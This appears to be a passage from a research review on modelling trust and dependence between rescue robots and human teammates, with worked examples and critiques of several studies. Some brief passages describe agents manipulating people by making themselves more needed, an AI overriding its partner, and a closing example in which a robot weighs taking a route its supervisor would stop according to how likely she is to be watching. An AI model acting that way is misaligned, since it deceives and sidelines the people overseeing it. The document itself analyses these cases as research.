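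The network also distinguishes two kinds of two-way dependence. If the medic and the robot need each other to free the same victim, their dependence is mutual, and either would defeat its own goal by not helping the other. If each needs the other for a different goal, their dependence is reciprocal, and they have to arrange an exchange.

An agent can overlook a real dependence because it overrates its own abilities or underrates its partner's. It can also believe in a dependence that does not exist because it underrates its own abilities or overrates its partner's. Suppose the medic depends on the robot to move a slab so she can reach a victim. The robot's battery is nearly flat and an aftershock has cut power to the charger at the entrance, so the robot also depends on the medic for the spare battery in her pack.

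The robot, however, believes that the charger still works and that it can recharge alone, so it asks the medic for nothing and drives off to the entrance. She doesn't know that its battery is low, so she never offers the spare. Each could help the other and neither has refused, but the slab stays in place. Telling the robot that the charger is dead would be enough to start the exchange, because the robot would then believe that it depends on her, as it already does.

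An agent that believes it depends on a partner already believes that the partner is able to help, which is one part of trust. It may still doubt that the partner will help, so Falcone and Castelfranchi narrow the list of able partners to those the agent also believes are sufficiently motivated. A partner is often motivated by its own dependence. For example, a robot that needs the spare battery has a reason to move the slab.

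Because these lists rest on beliefs, an agent can change its position by changing what others believe. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways for an agent to make itself more needed. It can leave another agent without a resource, give it a new goal that it cannot reach alone, or make competitors seem less capable. A machine that represents people's dependence on it could use this knowledge to inform or manipulate them, and the representation does not determine which.

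### A simulated dependence network

In *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies*, Falcone and Sapienza built a computer simulation of the theory. Six software agents tried to arrange blocks on a table. Three represented people and could move cylinders and cones, while three represented robots and could move cubes and spheres. They posted requests on a shared board and helped each other when each could supply what the other needed. An agent dealt only with partners whose estimated reliability was above its own threshold, which was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

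Over 1,000 runs, the least selective agents scored highest, averaging 1.39 points out of a possible 6, against 1.27 for the most selective. Only 53% of the tasks they delegated succeeded, compared with 76% for the most selective agents, but they delegated about five times as large a share of their tasks. A failure did them little harm because they could try again.

Falcone and Sapienza then let each agent use dependence only once and had it choose at random among acceptable partners. The most selective agents now scored slightly higher than the least selective, with 1.25 points against 1.21. The difference was just as small when the division between reliable and unreliable agents was sharper.

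Filtering partners by trust can therefore do more harm than good when help is scarce and failure does little damage. A medic under a beam is in the opposite situation. The simulation also cannot show that dependence networks improve teamwork, because it had no comparison group of agents without one. It did not test the part of the theory that distinguishes it from a table either, because the agents saw their world accurately, apart from some disagreement over failed actions. They had little chance to make the kind of mistake that sent the robot to a dead charger.

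Such a network would also take a lot of work to keep current outside a simulation. Six agents form 30 ordered pairs for every task, and each pair involves an objective relation, both parties' beliefs about it, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs. Rescue teams rarely have time to report all of that to a robot.

### Grids of outcomes

The social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley introduced interdependence theory in 1959. It describes how much a partner's choice matters, which neither a table nor a network shows. The theory leaves out the steps of a task and describes how good the result is for each party under every combination of choices.

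Suppose the robot can go ahead with a lift or wait, and the medic can help or not. The numbers below are the robot's outcomes, and higher is better:

| | Medic helps | Medic does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes ahead | 6 | 2 |
| Robot waits | 4 | 0 |

The average of the four cells is 3. The robot gets 4 on average when it goes ahead and 2 when it waits, so its own choice shifts the result by 1 in either direction. It gets 5 on average when the medic helps and 1 when she doesn't, so her choice shifts the result by 2. These shifts account for every cell. For example, going ahead with help gives 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and waiting without help gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. There is therefore no joint effect, meaning no further gain or loss from the particular combination of choices.

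The theory calls these influences actor control, partner control and joint control. The medic has twice as much influence on the robot's outcome as the robot does. But the robot doesn't need to predict what she will do to choose well, because going ahead is better by 2 points whether or not she helps.

Now suppose that an unassisted lift may tip the robot over, and that waiting is best if no help is coming:

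| | Medic helps | Medic does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes ahead | 6 | 0 |
| Robot waits | 2 | 4 |

The average result is still 3, but the robot's own choice no longer changes it. The medic's choice shifts the result by 1, and the joint effect is 2. The right decision therefore depends on what she will do. If she helps with probability *p*, going ahead yields 6*p* on average and waiting yields 4 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.5, so the robot should go ahead only if it thinks she is more likely than not to help.

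The medic has less control over the robot's average outcome in the second grid than in the first, but the robot needs to estimate her behaviour to make its choice only in the second. In the argument from interdependence, dependence therefore creates a need for a partner model only if the agent's best action changes with what the partner does. Designers could sometimes remove that condition, for instance by building a robot that cannot tip over. In the first grid, a partner model might still be useful for a different purpose, which is persuading the medic to help.

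The second grid is also the only one that involves trust as Razin and Feigh (2021) define it in *Committing to interdependence*. By their definition, relying on a partner must leave one worse off than not relying on them if the partner fails, and better off if the partner delivers. The robot takes no such risk in the first grid, because going ahead without help (2) is still better than waiting without help (0). Razin and Feigh express these conditions through the three kinds of control, which they calculate as full differences, so their figures for the first grid before scaling would be 2, 4 and 0, twice the shifts given above.

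The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers are hard to get. They should include things like regret and reputation, and the medic's numbers aren't directly comparable with the robot's because they have no common scale. People may also care about fairness or their partner's result, and so choose as if the grid were different. Unlike a table of task steps, the grid can't show when a warning would help or what it should contain.

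### Predicting when people will trust

Razin and Feigh tested whether measures taken from such grids predict people's decisions. They first reanalysed data from a competition in which 116 business-school students played 240 two-player games, with pay that depended on their choices. They focused on games in which one player decided whether to trust and the other decided whether to honour that trust. Forty-seven games in the half of the data used to fit models met the definition of trust, as did 59 in the half used to test predictions.

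Standard game theory assumes that the second player will choose the most profitable option and that the first player will anticipate this. That assumption alone explained 75.3% of the variation in decisions to trust. Models that used the interdependence measures predicted these decisions more accurately, and also did better than theories based on fairness or kindness. The best model needed only two quantities. One was the partner's own incentive to honour the trust. The other was a trust index adapted from the psychologist John Gottman's research on intimate relationships:

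Trust index = 1/2 + actor control / (2 × partner control)

Both kinds of control in this formula concern the outcomes of the person deciding whether to trust. The measures added little to predictions of whether the second player would honour the trust, because self-interest already explained 97.6% of that variation. In these games, a player who declined to trust got the same outcome whatever the partner did. This made partner control and joint control equal, so nobody could separate their effects to test the theory.

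A second experiment removed this limitation and added machines. Sixty people recruited online each responded to eight of 34 written scenarios, half with a human partner and half with a machine. Scenarios included deciding whether to let a stranger watch their luggage and whether to follow a robot's guidance during a fire. Each scenario came with a grid of outcomes, and an algorithm determined the partner's action.

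Models with only the interdependence measures reached 92% accuracy with one statistical method and 100% with another on the data used to fit them. A perfect score on that data mostly shows that a model is flexible enough to reproduce it. Errors were considerably higher on data held back from the fitting, but the interdependence models still did better than chance, which most of the game-theoretic rules barely did.

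The fitted models performed about equally well for human and machine partners, and Razin and Feigh argue that one account of trust can cover both. But most participants said they paid more attention to the grid than to the story, so they may have responded to the same kind of numbers in the same way without thinking much about who or what their partner was.

### From analysis to better teamwork

Coactive Design has the strongest practical result of any of these tools. Johnson's team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the method to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through disaster-response tasks. The team finished first out of 26. This is encouraging, but the teams also differed in software and experience, so the ranking doesn't show how much Coactive Design's tables contributed.

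The evidence for the other tools is about planning and prediction. The focus group thought the Interdependence and Trust Analysis would help people plan, but Centeio Jorge and colleagues did not compare teams designed with and without it. Razin and Feigh improved predictions of when people trust, given a grid of outcomes, but did not test whether an agent could use those predictions to work better with people.

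So far, researchers have only proposed using these tools inside an agent that works with real people. Centeio Jorge and colleagues imagine a machine that computes its own table, uses it to decide whom to ask for help, and explains that it fried the vegetables because it believed its partner was unable or unwilling to. Razin and Feigh suggest that a robot could use their measures to decide whether to trust a person and to estimate how likely that person is to trust it. Such a machine would have to fill in entries that researchers have so far supplied by hand. The rescue robot, for instance, would have to estimate from the medic's behaviour whether she is able and willing to help with a particular lift.

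## How an agent estimates whether to rely on a person

A robot that needs a medic's help with a lift cannot directly observe whether she is able and willing to give it. The robot forms its artificial trust in her from evidence it can observe, such as that she came at once the last two times it called, that she is now on another floor, and that she has been carrying people for three hours.

The idea grew out of research on people's trust in robots. In *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) objected that this research had left robots to either trust a person unconditionally, which is dangerous, or verify everything the person does, which is slow. In their example of taking apart an electric car battery, a person positions the battery and a robot loosens the screws. If the battery lies the wrong way round, the robot's screwdriver may hit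 the modules inside.

Alhaji and colleagues wanted the robot to reduce its speed or force when it had reason to doubt its partner, and to return to normal when the doubt passed. In human teams, trust tends to encourage trust in return, but they expected the robot to sometimes need to respond to high trust by trusting the person less. Someone who trusts the robot too much may take risks around it. They published this as a plan and had not yet run an experiment.

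Azevedo-Sa and colleagues introduced the term "artificial trust" in 2021. Their model compared a person's capabilities with the requirements of a task. Ali and colleagues used the same approach in 2022 to divide tasks between people and robots in simulation. Much of the later work comes from Delft University of Technology, where Carolina Centeio Jorge and colleagues have tried to estimate what a person will do as well as what they can do.

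### From visible signs to a decision

In Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, the process is a loop:

1. The agent observes a person's behaviour and the surroundings. The visible signs are called manifesta. How fast the medic works is one, and how often she answers a call is another.
2. From these signs the agent infers hidden traits, called krypta, such as skill or commitment.
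3. It forms beliefs about the person's competence and willingness for the task.
4. It predicts what she will do and makes a decision. It might delegate the task to her, offer help, take the task over or ask someone else.
5. It compares the outcome with its prediction and updates its beliefs.

The difficult step is inferring traits from signs, because one sign can have several explanations. A medic who stops lifting something halfway may be too weak, or she may have heard a child crying next door. The relevant traits also vary with the task. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a doctoral dissertation by Centeio Jorge (2026), shows how an agent could use ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model. The agent weights each quality according to the task and adds up the results.

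Leaving benevolence aside, suppose the robot rates a medic at 0.9 for ability and 0.4 for integrity. For lifting a heavy rock, it might put 90% of the weight on ability and 10% on integrity, which gives the medic a score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. For deciding which victim to save first, it might reverse the weights, which gives 0.45. Nobody has established what the weights should be. Centeio Jorge points out that if success depends only on being somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only trait that matters.

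Even when a person scores high, the decision also depends on risk, as in Mayer and colleagues' model. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, add urgency as a factor. The robot may let a medic it rates poorly carry a victim out of a burning room, because waiting for a better one would be worse. People in short-lived teams do not have time to observe each other at length, so they start from first impressions and what they have heard about each other, then adjust as they work. Psychologists call this swift trust, and a rescue robot would probably need something like it.

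Designers must also choose how much trust a task requires and what the agent should aim for. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) note in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* that the safest plan, the fastest plan and the plan people like best may all differ.

### Why skill is not enough

Suppose the robot's battery is flat and it can ask either of two medics, Ana or Ben, to bring a spare. Ana has taken up 10 of its 20 earlier requests and succeeded in nine of those 10. Ben has taken up 20 of 25 and succeeded in 14 of those 20. If the robot treats these rates as probabilities, it can multiply them to predict what will happen:

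| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Takes up the request | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Succeeds after taking it up | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Takes it up and succeeds | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Takes it up and fails | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Does not take it up | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Ana is the more skilled, but the robot is more likely to get its battery from Ben.

Multiplying is valid here because each success rate counts only the requests that the person took up. If Ana's 90% came from a training course in which she had to do every task, the robot would also have to assume that she does equally well on tasks she chooses. That is doubtful if she chooses the ones she finds easy.

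The robot also assumes that this request resembles the earlier ones. If Ana has been accepting short errands and declining long ones, her averages are a poor guide to how she will respond to a request for a battery three floors away. Finally, 10 attempts is a small sample. A medic whose true success rate was 70% would succeed at least nine times out of 10 about 15% of the time, so Ana may be no more skilled than Ben.

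The choice can reverse when a failure does serious harm. Suppose a success earns 10 points and an unanswered request earns none. If a failed delivery loses 2 points, Ben is the better choice, with an expected value of 5.1 points (0.56 × 10 − 0.24 × 2) against 4.4 for Ana. If it loses 20 points, perhaps because a dropped battery was the last one, Ana is the better choice, with 3.5 points against 0.8 for Ben. The two are equal when a failure loses about 5.8 points.

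If the agent subtracts 10 points for a failure, Ana scores 4.0 and Ben 3.2. If it also subtracts 3 points for an unanswered request, because a victim has to wait, Ben moves slightly ahead, by 2.6 to 2.5.

If each medic answers immediately, the robot can do better by asking one and turning to the other if the first declines. Asking Ana first succeeds with probability 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.73, assuming that Ben's chance of success is the same whether or not she declines. Asking Ben first gives only 0.65. The robot should therefore start with Ana, even though her combined score is lower, and it could not work this out from the combined scores alone.

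Competence and willingness also call for different responses and separate updates, so an agent has good reason to treat them differently, whether its model is explicit or implicit. The robot could help Ben by meeting him halfway, but it would do better to find out why Ana declines. If Ana ignores the next request, her take-up rate falls from 0.50 to 0.48, but her success rate stays at 0.90 because she has not attempted anything.

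### Looking for signs of reliability

A robot with new partners can't consult a record of 45 past requests. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) looked for signs that such a robot could use instead. In their online game, 54 people each spent ten minutes fetching products in a simulated supermarket for two software agents, X and Z. Players chose which agent to help, and could give up on a product or falsely report that they had collected it. A false report earned a player the same 10 personal points as an honest delivery, but the team lost 5 points.

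The researchers chose manifesta, or observable signs, for each of the three qualities. They took speed and economy of movement as signs of ability, and helping X more than Z as a sign of benevolence towards X. For integrity, they counted lies and abandoned tasks and checked whether these affected both agents equally. They then compared the signs with the players' self-ratings and with how much each player had done for X.

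Players had a fair idea of their own reliability. Their overall self-ratings correlated at 0.5 with the share of X's requests they fulfilled. The separate qualities were much harder to detect. Self-rated benevolence correlated at 0.3 with favouring X, and the correlations for ability and integrity were 0.2 or weaker. Favouring X correlated at 0.8 with fulfilling X's requests, but this is nearly true by definition because both measures count deliveries to X. The study barely tested the signs of integrity because very few players lied or gave up, even in a group that the researchers asked to imagine being paid by personal score.

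The players' own accounts of their goals were more informative. Of the 50 people who answered this question, 39 had tried to collect as many products as possible and 34 to be as fast as possible. About half had gone for products that were easy to recognise, and about half for nearby products. Only four of all the goals ticked were about helping one particular agent. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suspect that the effort and reward of a task are better indicators of a person's willingness than benevolence or integrity are.

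That is plausible for brief, impersonal work like that in the game. The agents followed a simple script, and some players said they did not see them as teammates. But a crew that has worked together for years may well do unpleasant jobs for one another out of loyalty. The agents in the game also did not use the signs, since the researchers calculated them from records of play.

Nobody can check such a model's estimate against a person's true trustworthiness. In their 2023 paper, Centeio Jorge and colleagues propose comparing an agent's decisions with those of simpler agents that always trust, never trust or choose at random. This test is sensible because a robot can verify that Ana brought the battery, even though it cannot verify that she has integrity. A model that gets the battery no more often than a rule of always asking the nearest person is not worth building.

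### Taking preferences into account

An agent can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the person. In an experiment in her dissertation, Centeio Jorge had 72 people rescue victims with two virtual robots, one robot per mission. The player and the robot were about equally able to do each task, so that only willingness would differ. Some victims were in water, which slowed the player down and set off a repetitive beep. She also told players to imagine that they disliked going in. After a trial run, players rated their willingness to work at an average of 5.8 out of 6 on dry ground and 3.8 in water.

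One robot used these ratings to give each player the areas they preferred. The other always divided the work the same way, giving both parties wet and dry areas. Some players could change the plan before the mission began. They made an average of 0.4 changes to the plan that used their ratings and 1.2 to the fixed one. Among the 64 players who preferred some tasks to others, 56% would rather work again with the robot that used their ratings, while 25% chose the other.

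Players did not trust the considerate robot reliably more, and they did not find the teamwork smoother with it. Every team rescued everyone in time with either robot. Teams finished about 19 seconds sooner when the player could change the plan, which suggests that this control was more useful than a robot that guessed well.

Players were also asked to rank what a robot should consider when it divides up work. Forty-eight put achieving all the goals first, and most put their own willingness third, after efficiency. Twenty-one volunteered that willingness should count for less when a task is critical, and eight said the same of urgent tasks. Players rated the importance of their willingness at 3.4 out of 7 for a single mission and 4.1 for a year of frequent missions.

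Centeio Jorge concludes that people want machines to respect their preferences in non-critical work but to put efficiency first when the stakes are high. But the experiment did not compare critical with non-critical tasks. Every player did the same simulated rescue, so the conclusion is based on what people said about situations they imagined.

It also concerns whether a robot should accommodate a preference, which is different from whether the robot should consider that preference when making predictions. In an emergency, the robot may reasonably ask Ana to do something she dislikes, but it still needs to know that she may not come.

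### Telling people how much the agent trusts them

In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that carried out the whole process of estimating whether to rely on a player during a ten-minute rescue game. The agent, a virtual robot called RescueBot like the one in Verhagen and colleagues' experiment, kept separate beliefs about the player's competence and willingness for searching rooms, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims.

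Each belief started at 0, and each relevant observation moved it up or down by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. For example, a false report about a critically injured victim lowered RescueBot's beliefs about the player's competence and willingness by 0.4 each. RescueBot also assumed that people prefer easier tasks and adjusted willingness accordingly. It added the two beliefs to get a trust score between −1 and 1. Its confidence in a belief grew as observations agreed. It relied on the player for a task only if trust and confidence were both above a threshold.

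The designers chose the size of these steps themselves. They also chose to add the beliefs together, so high competence can make up for low willingness. A player with a competence of 0.8 and a willingness of −0.4 gets a positive trust score of 0.4, even though a skilled partner who is unlikely to come is of little use.

The 120 participants, most of them aged 18 to 24 and with a background in computer science, played in six groups. RescueBot told one group nothing about its trust in them. The others received one of the following:

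- short messages that explained each change in trust as it happened
- live bar charts without explanations
- live charts with explanations
- occasional written summaries with explanations
- occasional charts with explanations

Players who received explanations trusted RescueBot more than players who were told nothing, with average ratings of 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.7, and they were also more satisfied. Players who saw only bar charts did not differ reliably from those told nothing on either measure. They also did not differ reliably from those who received explanations, so the study does not establish that explanations work better than charts.

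RescueBot's estimate of its partners' competence was also higher in three of the informed groups, at about 0.8 compared with 0.66. These players may have worked better, or they may have learned what raised their score. RescueBot's trust rose when a player announced a search and fell when a player found a victim in a room without having announced one. A player could therefore earn trust by announcing more searches. Announcing searches is useful in a damaged building, but a medic who wanted a good score might announce one she had no time to carry out.

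Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that a different student designed each style of communication, so the styles differed in several ways at once. RescueBot's trust estimates were also high throughout, so most players were told that it trusted them. Little is still known about how people react when a machine tells them it does not trust them.

RescueBot kept its estimates in all six groups, which is the more serious gap for the question of whether agents must model trust. The experiment could show the effect of telling people about artificial trust, but not whether artificial trust made RescueBot a better partner.

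### Whether a reliability estimate is trust

All these models forecast behaviour, and many philosophers would say that forecasting what a person will do is different from trusting them. Their standard example is Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that the people of Königsberg could set their clocks by him. The townspeople relied on Kant without trusting him to walk. If he had skipped his walk, they would have been surprised but not betrayed.

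In *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, Viehoff (2023) reviews the main theories of what turns reliance into trust. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, it is confidence in the other person's goodwill. Katherine Hawley requires a belief that the other person has a commitment and will meet it, while Richard Holton stresses the readiness to feel betrayed.

Viehoff discusses people who trust machines, where the usual doubt is whether a machine can have goodwill. In artificial trust, the machine does the trusting. Ana can have goodwill and make promises, but it is far from clear that a robot can have confidence in her goodwill or feel betrayed when she does not come. By these theories, a robot that gives her a probability of 0.45 merely relies on her, much as the people of Königsberg relied on Kant's regular walks.

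One reply is to adopt a broader theory of trust. C. Thi Nguyen holds that trusting something means relying on it without questioning whether it will do what we expect. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues describe a simple form of trust as planning to rely on something without gathering more information about its capabilities. A machine might meet these conditions, since neither involves feelings. But a robot that keeps collecting evidence about Ana and revising its estimate does not meet them, because it is still questioning her reliability. It would come closer if it rated her so highly that it no longer checked her work.

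The other reply is to concede the point and keep "trust" as a technical term, as Tielman and colleagues do. Viehoff argues that the choice between a narrow and a broad concept matters little as long as everyone shares the same one and knows what they are doing. But rescue workers and engineers may not share one. A medic who reads "my trust in you has decreased" may take it as a reproach, even though the robot has only lowered a number. The robot could give her the same information without seeming to reproach her by writing "I now expect you to be late."

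If artificial trust is a forecast of what a partner will do, the claim that agents must model trust is weaker. Evidence for artificial trust then shows only that agents should forecast their partners' behaviour, which few people would dispute.

The philosophers' distinction still captures something that a success rate leaves out. Suppose Ana promised to bring the battery and forgot, while Ben was on his way when a ceiling collapsed in front of him. A success rate counts one failure for each. A robot that kept track of promises and obstacles could treat Ben's failure as weak evidence about how he will handle the next request, and Ana's as stronger evidence. It would not need to be able to feel betrayed to make this better forecast.

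### Machines that judge people

Tielman and colleagues recorded a worry about machines that rate people, and it is well founded. Centeio Jorge notes that someone classed as untrustworthy may lose the chance of a job or a loan, and warns that machines that can distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. Defence is a particular concern in the dissertation, because such technology could help escalate armed conflicts.

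An agent can take a decision away from a person even when its estimate of them is accurate. In an example from the 2025 study, an artificial co-pilot correctly judges that its human partner cannot fly safely in fog and calls for help, although the partner is sure they don't need it.

Alhaji and colleagues answer that their robot is meant to guard against human error, not to judge anyone. They also expect people to gain autonomy, because someone whose robot checks for mistakes no longer has to watch the robot all the time. Their answer is convincing for a robot that slows its screwdriver when its partner looks away and discards that observation a minute later, but less so for a score kept on a worker from shift to shift, since an employer can use the score for purposes the designers never intended.

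Distrust can also perpetuate itself. If the robot stops calling Ana after a run of refusals, it will not find out that she was only busy that morning. She may also notice that it avoids her and become less cooperative, which would seem to confirm its distrust. RescueBot's confidence threshold protects people from hasty judgements, but it won't correct this distrust, because a long run of refusals makes the robot more confident. Designers could have the robot give old evidence less weight, or call Ana now and then when little depends on the answer.

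An explicit model has an advantage here, as Centeio Jorge argues, because people can read and challenge it. For example, when RescueBot found no victim where a player had reported one, it could send a message accusing the player of lying. In a real building, a colleague might have carried the victim out. A medic who reads the accusation can correct it. If the robot relied on an opaque learned policy instead, she might notice only that it no longer calls her.

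This is a reason to prefer explicit models even if implicit ones perform equally well. But a stored score is easier to copy into a personnel file than a tendency encoded in a neural network, so an explicit model needs rules about who may see the score and when to delete it.

People also need a way to overrule the agent. The willingness experiment suggests that this need not slow a team down, since the teams that could change the robot's plan finished sooner.

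## How an agent estimates and uses a person's trust in it

The medic's trust in the robot affects how she acts around it. If she doubts it, she may stop a lift that would have succeeded, and if she trusts it too much, she may stand under a beam that is about to slip. A robot that could estimate her trust could account for these reactions when choosing what to do. This estimate is separate from artificial trust, which concerns how far the robot can rely on her.

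### What an agent can observe

The most direct evidence of the medic's trust is her own rating, but she has to stop work when the robot asks for one. The robot can more easily record her behaviour, including how often she watches it, which jobs she hands over and when she takes a job away. It can also count its own successes and failures, which affect her trust.

Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues propose in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) that an AI system could also estimate trust from brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and adapt its explanations to the result. They have not tested this, and a medic's heart rate may rise in a damaged building for reasons unrelated to the robot.

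People's behaviour has causes besides trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people rated their trust in an AI system and chose whether to delegate fully, check its work or reject its help. They delegated fully in only 48 of 392 trials. In 79.3% of the high-trust trials, they still chose to check its work or reject its help.

Only three of the 48 full delegations came with low trust, so full delegation is a fairly good sign of trust. Keeping control is a poor sign of distrust, because people had high trust in half of the trials where they kept it. A robot that took every check as a sign of distrust would often misjudge a medic who is simply careful.

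### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimate trust mainly from the robot's record. They represent it with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, alpha and beta. In a simple version of the model:

alpha = 1 + success weight × number of successes

beta = 1 + failure weight × number of failures

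estimated trust = alpha / (alpha + beta)

The weights represent how strongly a person reacts to each kind of outcome. Suppose the medic's success weight is 1 and her failure weight is 2. If she has seen the robot succeed at eight lifts and fail at two, alpha is 9 and beta is 5, so her estimated trust is 9/14, or 0.64. Another success would raise it to 10/15 (0.67), while another failure would lower it to 9/16 (0.56).

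The failure would change her trust more than three times as much as the success would. This is partly because failures carry more weight, and partly because her trust is above the midpoint and so has further to fall than to rise.

Her trust also becomes steadier with experience. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the estimate is 0.66, and one more failure lowers it only to 0.65. This matches earlier findings that trust builds on its previous level, usually reacts more to failures than to successes, and settles over repeated interactions. In their full model, Guo and Yang also fit the starting values of alpha and beta to each person, because people differ in how much they trust a robot before it has done anything.

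They tested the model on data from 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. When the model received a person's first ten ratings and then every tenth one, its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only every 25th rating after the first ten, the error rose to 0.085.

The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang call some "oscillators", because their trust rose and fell in ways the drones' record did not explain, and others "disbelievers", because their trust stayed low throughout.

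The model only counts outcomes and ignores their order. A robot that failed twice and then succeeded eight times gets the same estimate as one that succeeded eight times and then failed twice, although the medic might reasonably suspect that the second robot has a new fault. The model also assumes that the robot's ability stays constant and that everyone can see immediately whether it succeeded. If the medic begins to stop every lift, the estimate does not change until she gives a new rating.

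Extending the model to larger teams is difficult too. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to teams of three people and an AI assistant, who divided influence over the team's answer among themselves. The adapted model predicted these divisions less accurately than simply assuming equal shares.

### Adding the person's behaviour

OPTIMo, an earlier model by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, does respond to what a person does. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes how it divides the work into short time windows and updates its estimate in two steps. It first predicts trust from the robot's performance, which is 1 when the robot is working well and 0 when it is failing:

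expected trust = previous trust + *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × change in performance

The model then corrects this prediction using the person's behaviour. If she takes control, her trust is more likely to be low or falling, unless she had another reason, such as a change of target. The model also uses her occasional trust ratings and the buttons she occasionally presses to report that her trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

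Xu fits the values of *a*, *b* and *c* to each person. For one participant, using three-second windows, they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. This person's expected trust rose by 0.0064 in each window while the robot worked well. It fell by 0.0118 when the robot first failed and by 0.0089 in each further window of failure. A minute of good work would add about 0.13, and a minute of failure would take away about 0.18.

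The data came from 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths. Xu trained a separate model on each person's first five sessions and tested it on the next five. The average error in predicting trust ratings was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with windows as long as a session.

Participants' trust in the robot was more closely related to their own interventions than to the robot's failures. But when they repeated a scenario, their trust ratings changed while they intervened about as often as before, so interventions alone would not have shown the change.

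Guo and Yang report that OPTIMo's error on their drone data was 0.139, almost twice that of their own model. To make the two models comparable, they removed interventions from OPTIMo, the evidence that most distinguishes it from their model. The result supports their rule for learning from successes and failures, but does not show that watching the person is useless.

A weakness of OPTIMo's rule is that it adds and subtracts fixed amounts, so the hundredth failure can reduce trust as much as the first. OPTIMo also needs training sessions with each new person, which a medic who first meets the robot after an earthquake cannot provide.

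Both models represent trust as a single quantity based on performance, and Xu told participants to leave the robot's intentions out of their ratings. The models therefore cover ability but omit benevolence and integrity, the other two qualities in Mayer and colleagues' account.

### Choosing actions with trust in mind

An estimate of trust is useful only if it changes what the agent does. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built such an estimate into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a formal method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. In their task, a robot and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object herself.

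The POMDP has the following parts:

- The state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it cannot.
- The observation is whether the person intervenes.
- The transitions describe how trust changes after each outcome. Chen and colleagues learned them from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to intervene and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or fell slightly after interventions.
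- The reward is the number of points the team earns for each object:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the person thinks the robot will succeed with probability *p*, she should expect letting it take the glass to earn 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. For the can, the threshold is two thirds. She cannot lose points by letting it take a bottle.

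People do not follow such thresholds exactly, so Chen and colleagues assume a person's chance of letting the robot continue rises smoothly with the expected points. By their formula, someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of success with the glass lets it continue about 86% of the time, compared with 14% for someone who thinks it has a 60% chance.

The robot can work backwards from these probabilities to estimate the person's trust. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities that she is the confident type (90% for every object) or the doubtful type (60%). If she lets it take the glass, the probability that she is confident rises from 50% to 86%. If she lets it take a bottle, that probability rises only to 52%, because a doubtful person would probably have let it take the bottle too. The robot therefore learns most about her trust from the glass, but if it starts there, she may intervene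 and the team would lose three points.

Chen and colleagues compared a robot that ignored trust with one that modeled it, in experiments with 201 people online and 20 people who worked with a real robot. The robot that ignored trust started with the glass, because it was worth the most, and then took the can and the bottles. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last, and its teams earned reliably more points in both experiments. People online intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass when the robot was trust-aware. People who worked with the trust-aware robot in person never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass.

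This is good evidence that the order of the objects mattered, but weaker evidence that the robot needed a model of trust, since an engineer could have told it to start with the bottles. Chen and colleagues did not test that fixed rule. The robot also always succeeded in these experiments, so fewer interventions could only help it. A model of trust would be more useful if some people were already willing to let the robot take the glass while others were not, and the robot had a reason to treat them differently.

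### Expected and surprising behaviour

Trust also affects how much freedom a robot has to do something its supervisor does not expect. Suppose the medic's map shows a corridor as blocked, but the robot knows it is open. The route she expects takes 10 minutes, and the corridor takes 6. If she sees the robot heading for the corridor, she will think it has made a mistake and stop it, and the trip will take 20 minutes in total.

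The best route depends on how likely she is to be watching. If that probability is *w*, the corridor takes 6(1 − *w*) + 20*w* minutes on average, or 6 + 14*w*. This is less than ten minutes only if *w* is below about 0.29. A medic who trusts the robot more will probably watch it less, so greater trust can make the corridor the better choice.

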